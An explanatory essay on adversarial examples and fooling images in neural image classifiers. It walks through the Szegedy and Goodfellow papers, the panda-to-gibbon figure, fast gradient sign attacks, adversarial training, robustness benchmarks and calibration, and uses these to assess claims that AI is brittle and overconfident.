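# The panda-to-gibbon image as an example of brittle, overconfident AI

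## The 2013 discovery that invisible changes mislead image classifiers

The panda-to-gibbon image comes from a machine learning paper of December 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that a neural network labelled correctly and changed it too slightly for a person to see. The network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Writers on AI have used the picture ever since to make two claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that AI systems are brittle, meaning that they work well under familiar conditions and fail abruptly outside them. The second is that they give wrong answers with great confidence.

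The panda image was a follow-up to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which had made the underlying effect widely known a year earlier. The paper's experiment is easier to follow with some background on how a program labels a picture.

### From pixels to confidence

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and scores each label on a fixed list. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a colour image 800 pixels wide and 600 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, all integers from 0 to 255, so the program receives 1.44 million numbers.

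The lecturers also work through an example using a four-pixel picture with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. A linear classifier scores the label "cat" by multiplying each value by a weight (here 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0) and adding up the results and a constant of 1.1, which gives −96.8. A neural network has several such layers with a simple nonlinear step between them, and may have millions of weights, but it also produces one score per label.

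A computer sets those weights during training. It runs labelled pictures through the classifier and measures the error with a loss function, whose value grows as the scores favour wrong labels. It then calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss and how strongly the loss will respond. The computer nudges each weight in that direction and repeats the process many times.

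The same calculation can also be applied to the picture's pixels. In the toy example, raising the second pixel by 1 lowers the cat score by 0.5, and raising the fourth by 1 increases it by 2. Lecturers at the University of Toronto teach the attack this way, keeping the weights fixed and taking the gradient with respect to the pixels.

Raw scores are awkward to interpret. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, uses scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog, which add up to 3.5, and nothing stops such a score from being negative. Softmax, the last step of most classifiers, turns them into shares of 100%. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

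confidence in label i = e^(score i) ÷ sum of e^(score j) over all labels j

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the last score rises to 6, its exponential rises to 403 and its label's probability to about 98%. The first label's probability falls from 67% to under 2%, although its score has not changed.

Researchers call this share the classifier's confidence. It measures how far one score exceeds the others. Only a comparison with actual accuracy can show whether answers given with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. Softmax also divides the full 100% among the labels it has, even when none of them fits.

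### Adversarial examples and fooling images

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. A person looking at the altered panda image still sees a panda. A fooling image, which Goodfellow and colleagues call a rubbish class example, shows nothing a person recognizes, yet a classifier labels it with high confidence. In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) treat adversarial examples as false negatives, where the classifier misses an object that is there, and fooling images as false positives, where it reports one that isn't.

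In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), the statistician Cosma Shalizi says that Szegedy's team looked for the smallest change that alters a label, while Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who made the best-known fooling images, looked for the largest change that leaves the label the same.

The term "adversarial example" is also used more broadly than this. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) applies it to any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Goodfellow prefers this broad definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), although he coined the term in its narrow sense while helping to write the 2013 paper. The narrow sense is the right one for the 2013 experiments.

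### How Szegedy's team came across the effect

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on evading classifiers back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the email readable. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear classifier.

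In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients instead of guesswork to evade nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. They tried the method on handwritten digits and PDF malware. Yuan and colleagues point out, though, that a person could easily spot the changes in the digits.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team was studying what features a network had learned, not security, when it looked for the smallest change to a picture that would switch the network's label. The team expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes were almost invisible. In an undated Scale AI interview, Szegedy dates the finding to 2011 and admits that he set it aside for almost two years out of laziness, until Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on various oddities of neural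 networks. Several contributors dropped out, and this finding became most of the paper. The machine learning conference ICLR (2024) named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, crediting it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

### The search for the smallest change

Let x be the original picture, a list of m numbers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let r be the list of changes, f the classifier, and l a wrong label of the experimenter's choice. Szegedy and colleagues set out to solve this problem:

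minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

‖r‖₂ is the overall size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r. The first condition requires the classifier to give the altered picture the chosen wrong label. The second requires every pixel to stay within the valid range, from black to full intensity.

The team could not solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that chooses each step from recent gradients while keeping every pixel in range. They minimized c|r| + loss(x + r, l) and varied c to find a small r that still produced the wrong label. Since this only approximates the minimum, even smaller changes may exist.

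The experiment is evidence of brittleness, but it doesn't settle whether the classifiers are overconfident. It searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label, so an exact solution would sit right at the border between two labels, where neither has a clear lead. The paper accordingly reports labels and error rates but gives no confidence figures for its altered pictures. Biggio and colleagues had instead fixed how much the attacker could change, then pushed the altered input as far past the border as possible.

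### Ostriches and unreadable digits

The best-known results concern AlexNet, which had beaten conventional methods by a wide margin in the 2012 round of ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. Szegedy and colleagues randomly picked pictures that AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for changes that would produce the label "ostrich, Struthio camelus". AlexNet gave that label to every altered picture in their figure. The root-mean-square distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples on the 0-to-1 scale, which corresponds to a typical change of less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The team had to magnify the differences tenfold to make them visible in print.

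They reported the same outcome for every network and picture they tried. One of the networks had about a billion parameters and had learned from some 10 million YouTube images without labels. A car detector built on it stopped recognizing cars in the altered pictures.

Most of the measurements come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. The team trained three linear classifiers, with light, moderate and heavy penalties on large weights; two neural networks, with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units; and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input. The two neural networks misclassified about 1.6% of ordinary test digits. Distortions of around 0.06 were enough to reduce their accuracy from near-perfect to zero.

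The team compared these changes with random noise and found that damage to the picture alone doesn't explain the errors. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times the size of the deliberate changes, which left the digits hardly readable. The classifier still got 51% of them right. At a standard deviation of 0.1, noise caused no errors in the two neural networks, and at 0.3 it caused about 5%. The direction of a change therefore matters a great deal, and a network that tolerates heavy noise can still fail on a faint change in the right direction.

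The linear classifiers were fooled too, which later accounts of "deep learning's" weakness tend to omit. A heavier penalty on large weights increased the average change needed to fool them from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the error rate on ordinary test digits from 7.4% to 20%.

### Do the same pictures mislead other networks?

The search is tailored to one network, and the obvious guess is that it exploits accidents of that network's training. To test this, the team fed digits altered for one classifier to the others. Researchers now use the word transfer for the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to mislead another. A selection of the results:

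| Altered to mislead | Tested on | Errors on altered digits | Errors under random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, moderate penalty | Linear, light penalty | 87.1% | 5.0% |
| Linear, light penalty | Linear, moderate penalty | 11.7% | 10.1% |
| Linear, heavy penalty | Neural network, 100 units | 48.1% | 0% |
| Neural network, 200 units | Neural network, 100 units | 20.3% | 0% |
| Neural network, 100 units | Neural network, 200 units | 6.6% | 0% |
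| Neural network, 100 units | Autoencoder-based | 2% | 0.8% |

The results are much more uneven than the usual summary, "adversarial examples transfer", suggests. The 87.1% is striking, but the 11.7% for the reverse direction is next to nothing, because the tested classifier already got 10% of the unaltered digits wrong. Between the two neural networks, which differ only in width, the figures are 6.6% one way and 20.3% the other. Those are low, but larger noise produced no errors there, so some of the effect does transfer. Part of the spread also comes from the size of the changes, because digits altered for the heavily penalized classifier were distorted more than twice as much as those altered for the smaller neural network.

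All these classifiers had learned from the same digits, which might explain the overlap. The team therefore split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks of identical design on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of test digits altered to mislead the first, compared with 2.4% of digits altered with random noise of similar size. When the team enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, keeping their direction, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. Enlarged changes designed to mislead the second network caused a 27% error rate in the first. The team wrote that the effect weakens considerably across training sets, and the higher error rates depend on the enlargement.

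Later attacks were far more effective. In a 2016 result by Liu and colleagues, which Goodfellow reproduces, images designed to mislead four large photograph classifiers at once reduced a fifth classifier's accuracy to at most 6%. Goodfellow credits Szegedy's team with first observing this transfer between classifiers, but Biggio and Roli point to their own 2013 paper, in which the attacker trains a substitute classifier on similar data and designs the attack against it.

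### Why the authors were puzzled

Goodfellow recalls that until about 2013, classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that few researchers were interested in contrived ones. By the time of the paper, networks did well on pictures they had not seen in training, and researchers assumed these networks could also handle a familiar photograph with imperceptible changes. Szegedy and colleagues found that they could not, and asked how a network that generalizes so well could fail on images indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

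"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively suggested that the bad inputs form "pockets" that are extremely rare yet lie close to almost every picture, much like the rational numbers on the number line. There is a fraction between any two points on the line, but a number drawn at random from the line has zero probability of being one. Similarly, a test set of ordinary pictures would practically never include a bad input, and random noise would rarely hit one, but a directed search would find one near almost every picture. The researchers acknowledged that they did not know how common such inputs were.

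They also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a small change. Their upper limits for the eight layers, which range from 2.75 to 11, multiply to nearly 800,000. But as they acknowledged, an upper limit only shows that the network *could* be unstable. Shalizi found it unpersuasive as an explanation because it describes the network as a whole and not its behaviour near a particular picture. Shalizi suspected that the networks were doing what they were trained to do. Training rewards correct labels on the pictures supplied, but nothing enforces smooth behaviour in the big gaps between them in the space of possible images. At the reading group where Shalizi presented the paper, David Choi suggested that high dimension itself might be the cause, since most points in a space with very many dimensions lie close to some border.

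As a remedy, the team tried mixing freshly altered digits into the training set. A small network trained this way misclassified under 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for one trained with only the penalty on large weights. These results don't show whether the network resisted new attacks, and Shalizi wondered whether the procedure merely moved the bad inputs somewhere else.

The pockets idea fits the noise results well but is hard to reconcile with the transfer results. If bad inputs lay in isolated pockets, a twin network trained on different digits should have its pockets in different places. Enlarging a change should also move a picture out of its pocket, yet the enlarged changes still misled the original network every time and misled the twin more often than before. The bad inputs seem to fill a broad region instead. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the pockets idea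 a year later, in the paper with the panda, and argued that the networks fail because they behave too much like simple linear classifiers.

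## The panda labelled a gibbon

The 2013 search for adversarial examples was too slow to run repeatedly during training, and Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a faster way to make them. Their panda figure shows the method applied to GoogLeNet, a neural network trained to label ImageNet photographs. The figure is laid out as a sum. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph, on the left, "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The middle image is a pattern resembling coloured static, which the team multiplied by 0.007 before adding it to the photograph. The result, on the right, looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

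The network was therefore far more confident in the wrong label than it had been in the right one. The method only pushes a picture away from its correct label, so nobody had chosen "gibbon", which just happened to score highest. Researchers still use pandas to introduce the problem, as the theory paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) does.

### One step in the worst direction

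The team called its technique the fast gradient sign method. It calculates the change η as follows:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how the loss responds to a small increase in each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each response is positive or negative. Every pixel value then moves by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. This takes one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 search needed many.

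The fixed step size also affects confidence. The 2013 search stopped near the border between two labels, but the new method may move a picture far past it, where the wrong label scores much higher than the others.

An ordinary image file uses 8 bits for each colour value. According to the paper, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of such a file after GoogLeNet converts the values to its own scale. Goodfellow added in a 2015 blog post, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that the team had altered the 32-bit numbers fed to the network, and that the change was too small to affect the 8-bit image used for publication. If so, the printed "gibbon" has the same pixel values as the printed panda, and a reader who ran it through GoogLeNet would presumably get "panda" again.

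So the most famous adversarial example would stop working if it were saved as a normal picture. Other examples are sturdier. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Kurakin and colleagues in which adversarial examples still misled a classifier after being photographed, despite changes in lighting. Sturdier changes can be easier to see, however. In another case the paper cites, researchers altered a picture of a cat so that it would be classified as a computer even after geometric transformations, and the cat took on computer-like features. Standard tests now allow changes of four or eight whole steps out of 255, which a normal image file can store.

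### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow's team explained the effect with a linear classifier. If w is the list of weights and w·x the weighted sum of the inputs, the altered picture's score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises the score most by increasing every input with a positive weight and decreasing every input with a negative one, each by the full ε. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

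A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If every weight had size 0.01, a figure invented for illustration, and every input moved by 0.007, each input would shift the score by only 0.00007. If all the shifts were in the same direction, they would add up to about 10.5. If their signs were random, most of the shifts would cancel out, and the typical total would be 0.00007 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.03.

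This partly explains the confidence as well as the error. Softmax uses exponentials, so adding 10.5 to one label's score multiplies its exponential by about 36,000. That is enough to raise the label's probability from 0.5% to more than 99%.

The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example small enough to check by hand, with ten inputs and ten weights of 1 or −1. Moving each input by 0.5, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score from −3 to 2 and the probability of the wrong class from 5% to 88%. The post also describes a linear classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. It was right only about 3% of the time, but adding a fraction of its "goldfish" weights to a picture made it label the picture "goldfish". When the classifier was trained with only a light penalty on large weights, near-invisible changes produced wrong labels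 at 100% confidence.

A neural network isn't linear as a whole, but Goodfellow's team argued that the popular designs are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, because researchers choose components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. If the team is right, the near-linearity that makes these networks easy to train also causes the weakness.

### The digit results and adversarial training

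The panda is a single picture, and the paper's error rates come mainly from MNIST's handwritten digits. For these, the team changed pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, much more than for the panda. This is about 64 on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file, and anyone can see it. The team defends the larger change by arguing that each pixel in these images essentially means "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits easily. The digit results therefore concern visible changes that preserve meaning, a weaker requirement than invisibility.

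At that step size, a linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similar network got 87.15% wrong and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. These averages are better evidence of overconfidence than the panda image, which could be an unusual case.

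The fast method also made adversarial training practical. At each stage of training, the team generated new adversarial versions of the digits against the current network, kept the correct labels, and gave equal weight to the loss on the ordinary and altered digits. Because the altered digits kept changing, the network couldn't simply memorize them. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size instead left it at 86.2%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the changes. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary digits. A larger network averaged 0.78% errors with it and 1.14% without.

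Confidence improved much less than accuracy. When the trained network mislabelled an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate applies only to the one-step attack that the network trained against. Researchers now mostly use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and brings the picture back within the permitted limit after each one.

### Does the linear explanation hold?

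Its biggest success is explaining transfer between networks. If a change works because of its direction, not the exact point it reaches, it should also mislead other networks with similar weights, which networks trained on the same task tend to have. The team found that when the maxout network and the linear softmax classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The paper acknowledges that this leaves some shared mistakes unexplained.

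Recent measurements also suggest that bad inputs fill broad regions rather than the scattered pockets Szegedy's team proposed. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 CIFAR-10 pictures for the nearest border with another label, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the border grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and directions in between usually also led to a border. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial examples become easier to make as pictures gain more inputs, as the formula predicts. But several other theories predict this too, and the paper leaves open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks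 is responsible.

The explanation's central assumption, that the network behaves linearly between the two pictures, has held up less well. Many neural networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to find every kink along a straight line between two pictures. If the linear explanation were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. On digit and CIFAR-10 networks, the line between them crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The slope also changed too much from piece to piece for the network to be approximately linear along that line. The gradient at the original picture differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average.

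Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the assumption. That seems right for the strict version, but a looser version may still hold. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it can still work if the slope gets much steeper along the way, as long as enough of the signs stay the same. An average error of 250% could come from a steeper slope or from one that points in a different direction.

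Another of their findings fits less well with the diagnosis that networks are "too linear". Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines, which makes them *more* linear, and Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the borders between labels. Steepness may explain the vulnerability better. Under the formula ε × m × n, a linear classifier is vulnerable when its weights are large and safe when they are small enough.

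### Invisible patterns and overlapping features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2019. They argued that pictures contain patterns that people can't see but that do help predict the label, and that a network trained only for accuracy will use them. In this account, an attack replaces one class's hidden patterns with another's.

Their best-known evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels, which Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarize in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. The experimenters altered pictures towards a wrong label, then trained a new network on them with that label. To a person, a dog altered towards "cat" and labelled "cat" looks mislabelled. Yet the new network labelled ordinary, unaltered pictures correctly, so the alterations must have carried usable information about the classes.

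Gorton and Lewis accept the result but explain it differently. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions to store them in, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. On ordinary pictures few features are active at once and the interference stays small, but an attacker can nudge many features together until the network chooses an unrelated label. These changes would still contain traces of useful features, so superposition could also account for the mislabelled pictures. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a real photograph classifier. They also note that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

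The most direct test comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. When they gave an artificial network enough room to store every class separately, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Whether attacks on one network also worked on a second depended on how the features overlapped in each. When the training data left the arrangement of overlaps to chance, 5% of attacks carried over, compared with 98% when the data forced both networks into the same arrangement.

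The evidence from photographs is weaker. In networks that compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the attacks' side effects on other labels with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as a sufficient but not a necessary cause. They also consider the hidden-pattern theory incomplete, because the same pattern could be safe or fragile depending on how a network stores it.

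*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with between 10 and 20 for real photographs of a class. A set that large passes close to every picture, so a small change to a picture is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, which fits the theory but doesn't show whether smaller sets cause robustness or result from it.

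These accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. The linear argument explains how small changes can add up, while hidden patterns and superposition are possible explanations for why networks are sensitive to changes in particular directions.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Researchers measure defences by robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can alter each one within a set limit. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

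Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a standard set of four attacks. The most robust models scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Largest change per value | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
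| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

That is a lot of progress from zero, but a nearly invisible change to an image still lowers the best defended classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by about 17 percentage points. Even before an attack, that classifier is 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary one. The scores under attack are also upper limits, since a stronger attack might find changes that the standard four miss. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress on this measure may have stalled, or researchers may have moved on to other problems.

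Adversarial training seems to lower confidence. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks typically give 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 pictures they label correctly, while standard networks often give 95% or more.

Training on both text and images doesn't by itself remove the problem. Salvatore and colleagues also examined CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. A real photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a simple caption such as "an image of a cat". They easily found images that looked like noise but scored 0.6 or more, and these filled almost all of the 150,528 dimensions. There were as many such images for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". The experiment tested which images CLIP scores as good matches, not its robust accuracy, and CLIP is much older than the image-and-text models in use in 2026.

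### Are people immune?

In a 2015 post, Goodfellow called it a myth that nobody knows whether human brains make similar mistakes. He argued that adversarial examples transfer between models, so if brains worked the same way, the altered pictures would be optical illusions for people too, which they plainly aren't.

Three years later he co-authored the paper by Elsayed and colleagues, which complicates that answer. The team added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blur at the edge of human vision, then designed changes to pictures that would mislead all ten at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked which of two classes each picture belonged to. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. They also made more than when the team flipped the same change upside down before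 adding it, so added noise alone doesn't explain the effect.

In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, participants might see a picture of an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the attackers' target class more often than chance.

The experiment doesn't show that people are as easily fooled as GoogLeNet. Its changes to the images went up to 32 steps out of 255, or 40 when neither answer was right, and were visible on the screen. People who could look for as long as they liked generally still saw the original object. Goodfellow's claim holds for changes as faint as the panda's, but human vision responds to some of the same patterns when they are stronger and people have little time to look.

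Several later experiments, cited in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), found that images designed to steer adversarially trained networks also influenced people. To test how far this similarity goes, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each led two robust ImageNet classifiers to opposite answers, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched individual people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

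The first of those figures shows only that none of the four classifiers consistently matched people's choices better than the others, because two classifiers that always disagree on a two-way choice must average 50% agreement with people. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

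## Meaningless images labelled with near certainty, and Christian on uncertainty

The panda picture shows an animal, but in the same month Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, reported that neural networks also give near-certain labels to images in which people see no object. The team had hoped instead to produce pictures that people would recognize.

### Breeding images by confidence

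The method imitates natural selection. A computer takes an image, changes it at random and runs it through a classifier. If the classifier is more confident in some label for the new image than for any earlier one, the computer keeps the new image as the best for that label. It then picks another of the images it has kept and repeats the process. The computer selects images only by the classifier's confidence, and no person judges what they look like.

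The team tried two ways of storing an image. One stores every pixel value separately and starts from random noise, so the results look like television static. The other stores a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The network's building blocks include sine waves and bell curves, which produce repetition and symmetry. This second format could produce meaningful pictures. On the website Picbreeder, people had already used it to breed recognizable pictures by picking the ones they liked, and a classifier's top label often fitted the name the breeder had chosen.

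The first target was LeNet, a network that misread only 0.94% of ordinary handwritten digits. In under 50 generations, every run with separate pixels produced images for all ten digits that LeNet labelled with at least 99.99% confidence, though none looked like handwriting. Images in the patterned format reached that confidence just as easily.

LeNet had learned from only 60,000 images, so the team suspected that a larger training set might prevent the problem. They repeated the experiment on AlexNet, which had learned from 1.3 million photographs. With separate pixels, the median confidence after 20,000 generations was only 21.59%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 labels reached 99% or more. With patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The popular summary that networks see objects in static is therefore right for digits but mostly wrong for photographs, where high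 confidence came mainly from patterned images.

"Meaningless" is also a little strong for some of those patterns, because someone who knows the label can often see where it came from. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish on the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence usually fell slightly. They concluded that the networks learn parts and textures more than the overall arrangement of an object.

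### Teaching a network to reject them

To help LeNet recognise such images, the team added an eleventh label, "fooling image". They trained a new network with this label, bred new images to fool it, and repeated the process until they had 15 networks. By then fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the network's median confidence on newly bred images was still 99.15%.

The remedy worked much better on photographs. After the team added 9,000 fooling images under a 1,001st label, the network's median confidence in newly bred patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures. It had apparently learned to detect the image generator's style, which is easier than detecting that a picture shows nothing. Images from a different generator might still fool it.

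### Why the confidence is so high

In the explanation that Nguyen and colleagues favour, training divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label, and real photographs occupy only a tiny part of each region. An image in the "starfish" region can therefore be far from the border with any other label and also far from every photograph of a starfish. The classifier's confidence reflects only the image's distance from the border. The huge sets of high-confidence images that Salvatore and colleagues measured in 2026 fit this account well.

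A classifier of this type estimates p(y|X), the probability of label y given image X. A generative model also estimates p(X), how likely the image is to occur, and a system could use a low p(X) to discount a confident label. In 2014 such models couldn't handle images as large as ImageNet's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one on digits, and it mislabelled 97.5% of adversarial examples. That counts against the idea that generative models are naturally robust. It doesn't settle the proposal about fooling images, because the test measured wrong labels on altered digits, not whether the model assigned low probability to strange images.

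Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that small classifiers don't need specially bred images to go wrong. They generated random noise, with no search at all, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any label more than 50% confidence:

| Classifier | Trained on | Noise images labelled | Average confidence in those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax | Digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
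| Maxout network, separate output for each digit | Digits | 68% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Linear softmax classifier | Digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | Digits | 0% | none |

Softmax probabilities must add up to 100% across the ten digits, whatever the picture. With separate outputs, as in the second row, the network can reject all ten, yet it still confidently labelled 68% of the noise. The forced choice therefore explains only part of the overconfidence. Goodfellow's team attributes the problem to the near-linear behaviour discussed earlier, since a linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data.

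The RBF (radial basis function) network in the last row works differently. It scores a label by

p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀ β (x − μ))

where μ is a point in the space of images and β makes the exponent more negative as x moves away from μ. The network can only be confident near μ. It isn't hard to mislead, and got 55.4% of adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Overconfidence is therefore not an inevitable property of classifiers.

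However, RBF networks generalize poorly, because even a harmless change to a digit can take it too far from μ. When the team built deeper versions with enough resistance to attack, these networks had high error rates even on their own training data. *Open-Category Classification*, a page on AI safety, illustrates the difficulty by quoting a speaker who wants a classifier that covers as little as possible beyond five example burritos, while leaving room for a new one.

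### Confidence on ordinary photographs

How far to trust a classifier's confidence on the pictures it was built for depends on its calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. None of the evidence above shows how well calibrated a classifier is on those pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues report in their supplement that, on 50,000 ordinary photographs, AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% when its label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. The overall median was 60.3%, and the network was right 57.4% of the time. A proper calibration test would compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, but these figures do show that AlexNet's labels for ordinary photographs were more likely to be right when its confidence was higher. Yet it was as confident about the typical patterned image as about a photograph it labelled correctly.

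A good calibration score on familiar pictures is therefore no evidence that a classifier is well calibrated on unfamiliar ones or under attack. The fooling images also don't show that a classifier is badly calibrated in normal use, since the search that produced them kept whichever images scored highest.

### Christian's argument

Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) ends with a chapter called "Uncertainty". According to SuperSummary's study guide, the chapter opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm, which sunlight had caused. Christian then turns to deep-learning systems that identify random static as objects with high confidence. The guide does not mention the panda image.

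Images of static illustrate Christian's argument better than the panda would. He objects that vision systems have no way to answer "none of the above", which would be the right answer for static. GoogLeNet's list included the correct label for the panda, but the network still gave "gibbon" 99.3% confidence, so adding "none of the above" would not obviously have helped. The digit experiments also show that adding the option isn't enough, because the network has to learn when to use it.

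Christian's main example of the problem comes from Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, who calls it the open category problem. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Dietterich describes a system his group built to monitor water quality by identifying stream insects from photographs. It had learned 54 groups of insects and did well in tests. But real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the system was bound to assign each of these to one of the 54 groups. SuperSummary attributes these errors to the lack of colour in the images, but Dietterich attributes them to the fixed list of groups.

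The group tried rejecting any image that the system labelled with low confidence. At the setting where both kinds of error were equally common, the system rejected over 20% of the insects it was trained to identify and accepted over 20% of the unfamiliar objects. This is more useful evidence for practice than static is, since nobody designed the twigs to fool the system. The result is also less extreme, because low confidence did catch most of the unfamiliar objects, though not enough for the system to be usable.

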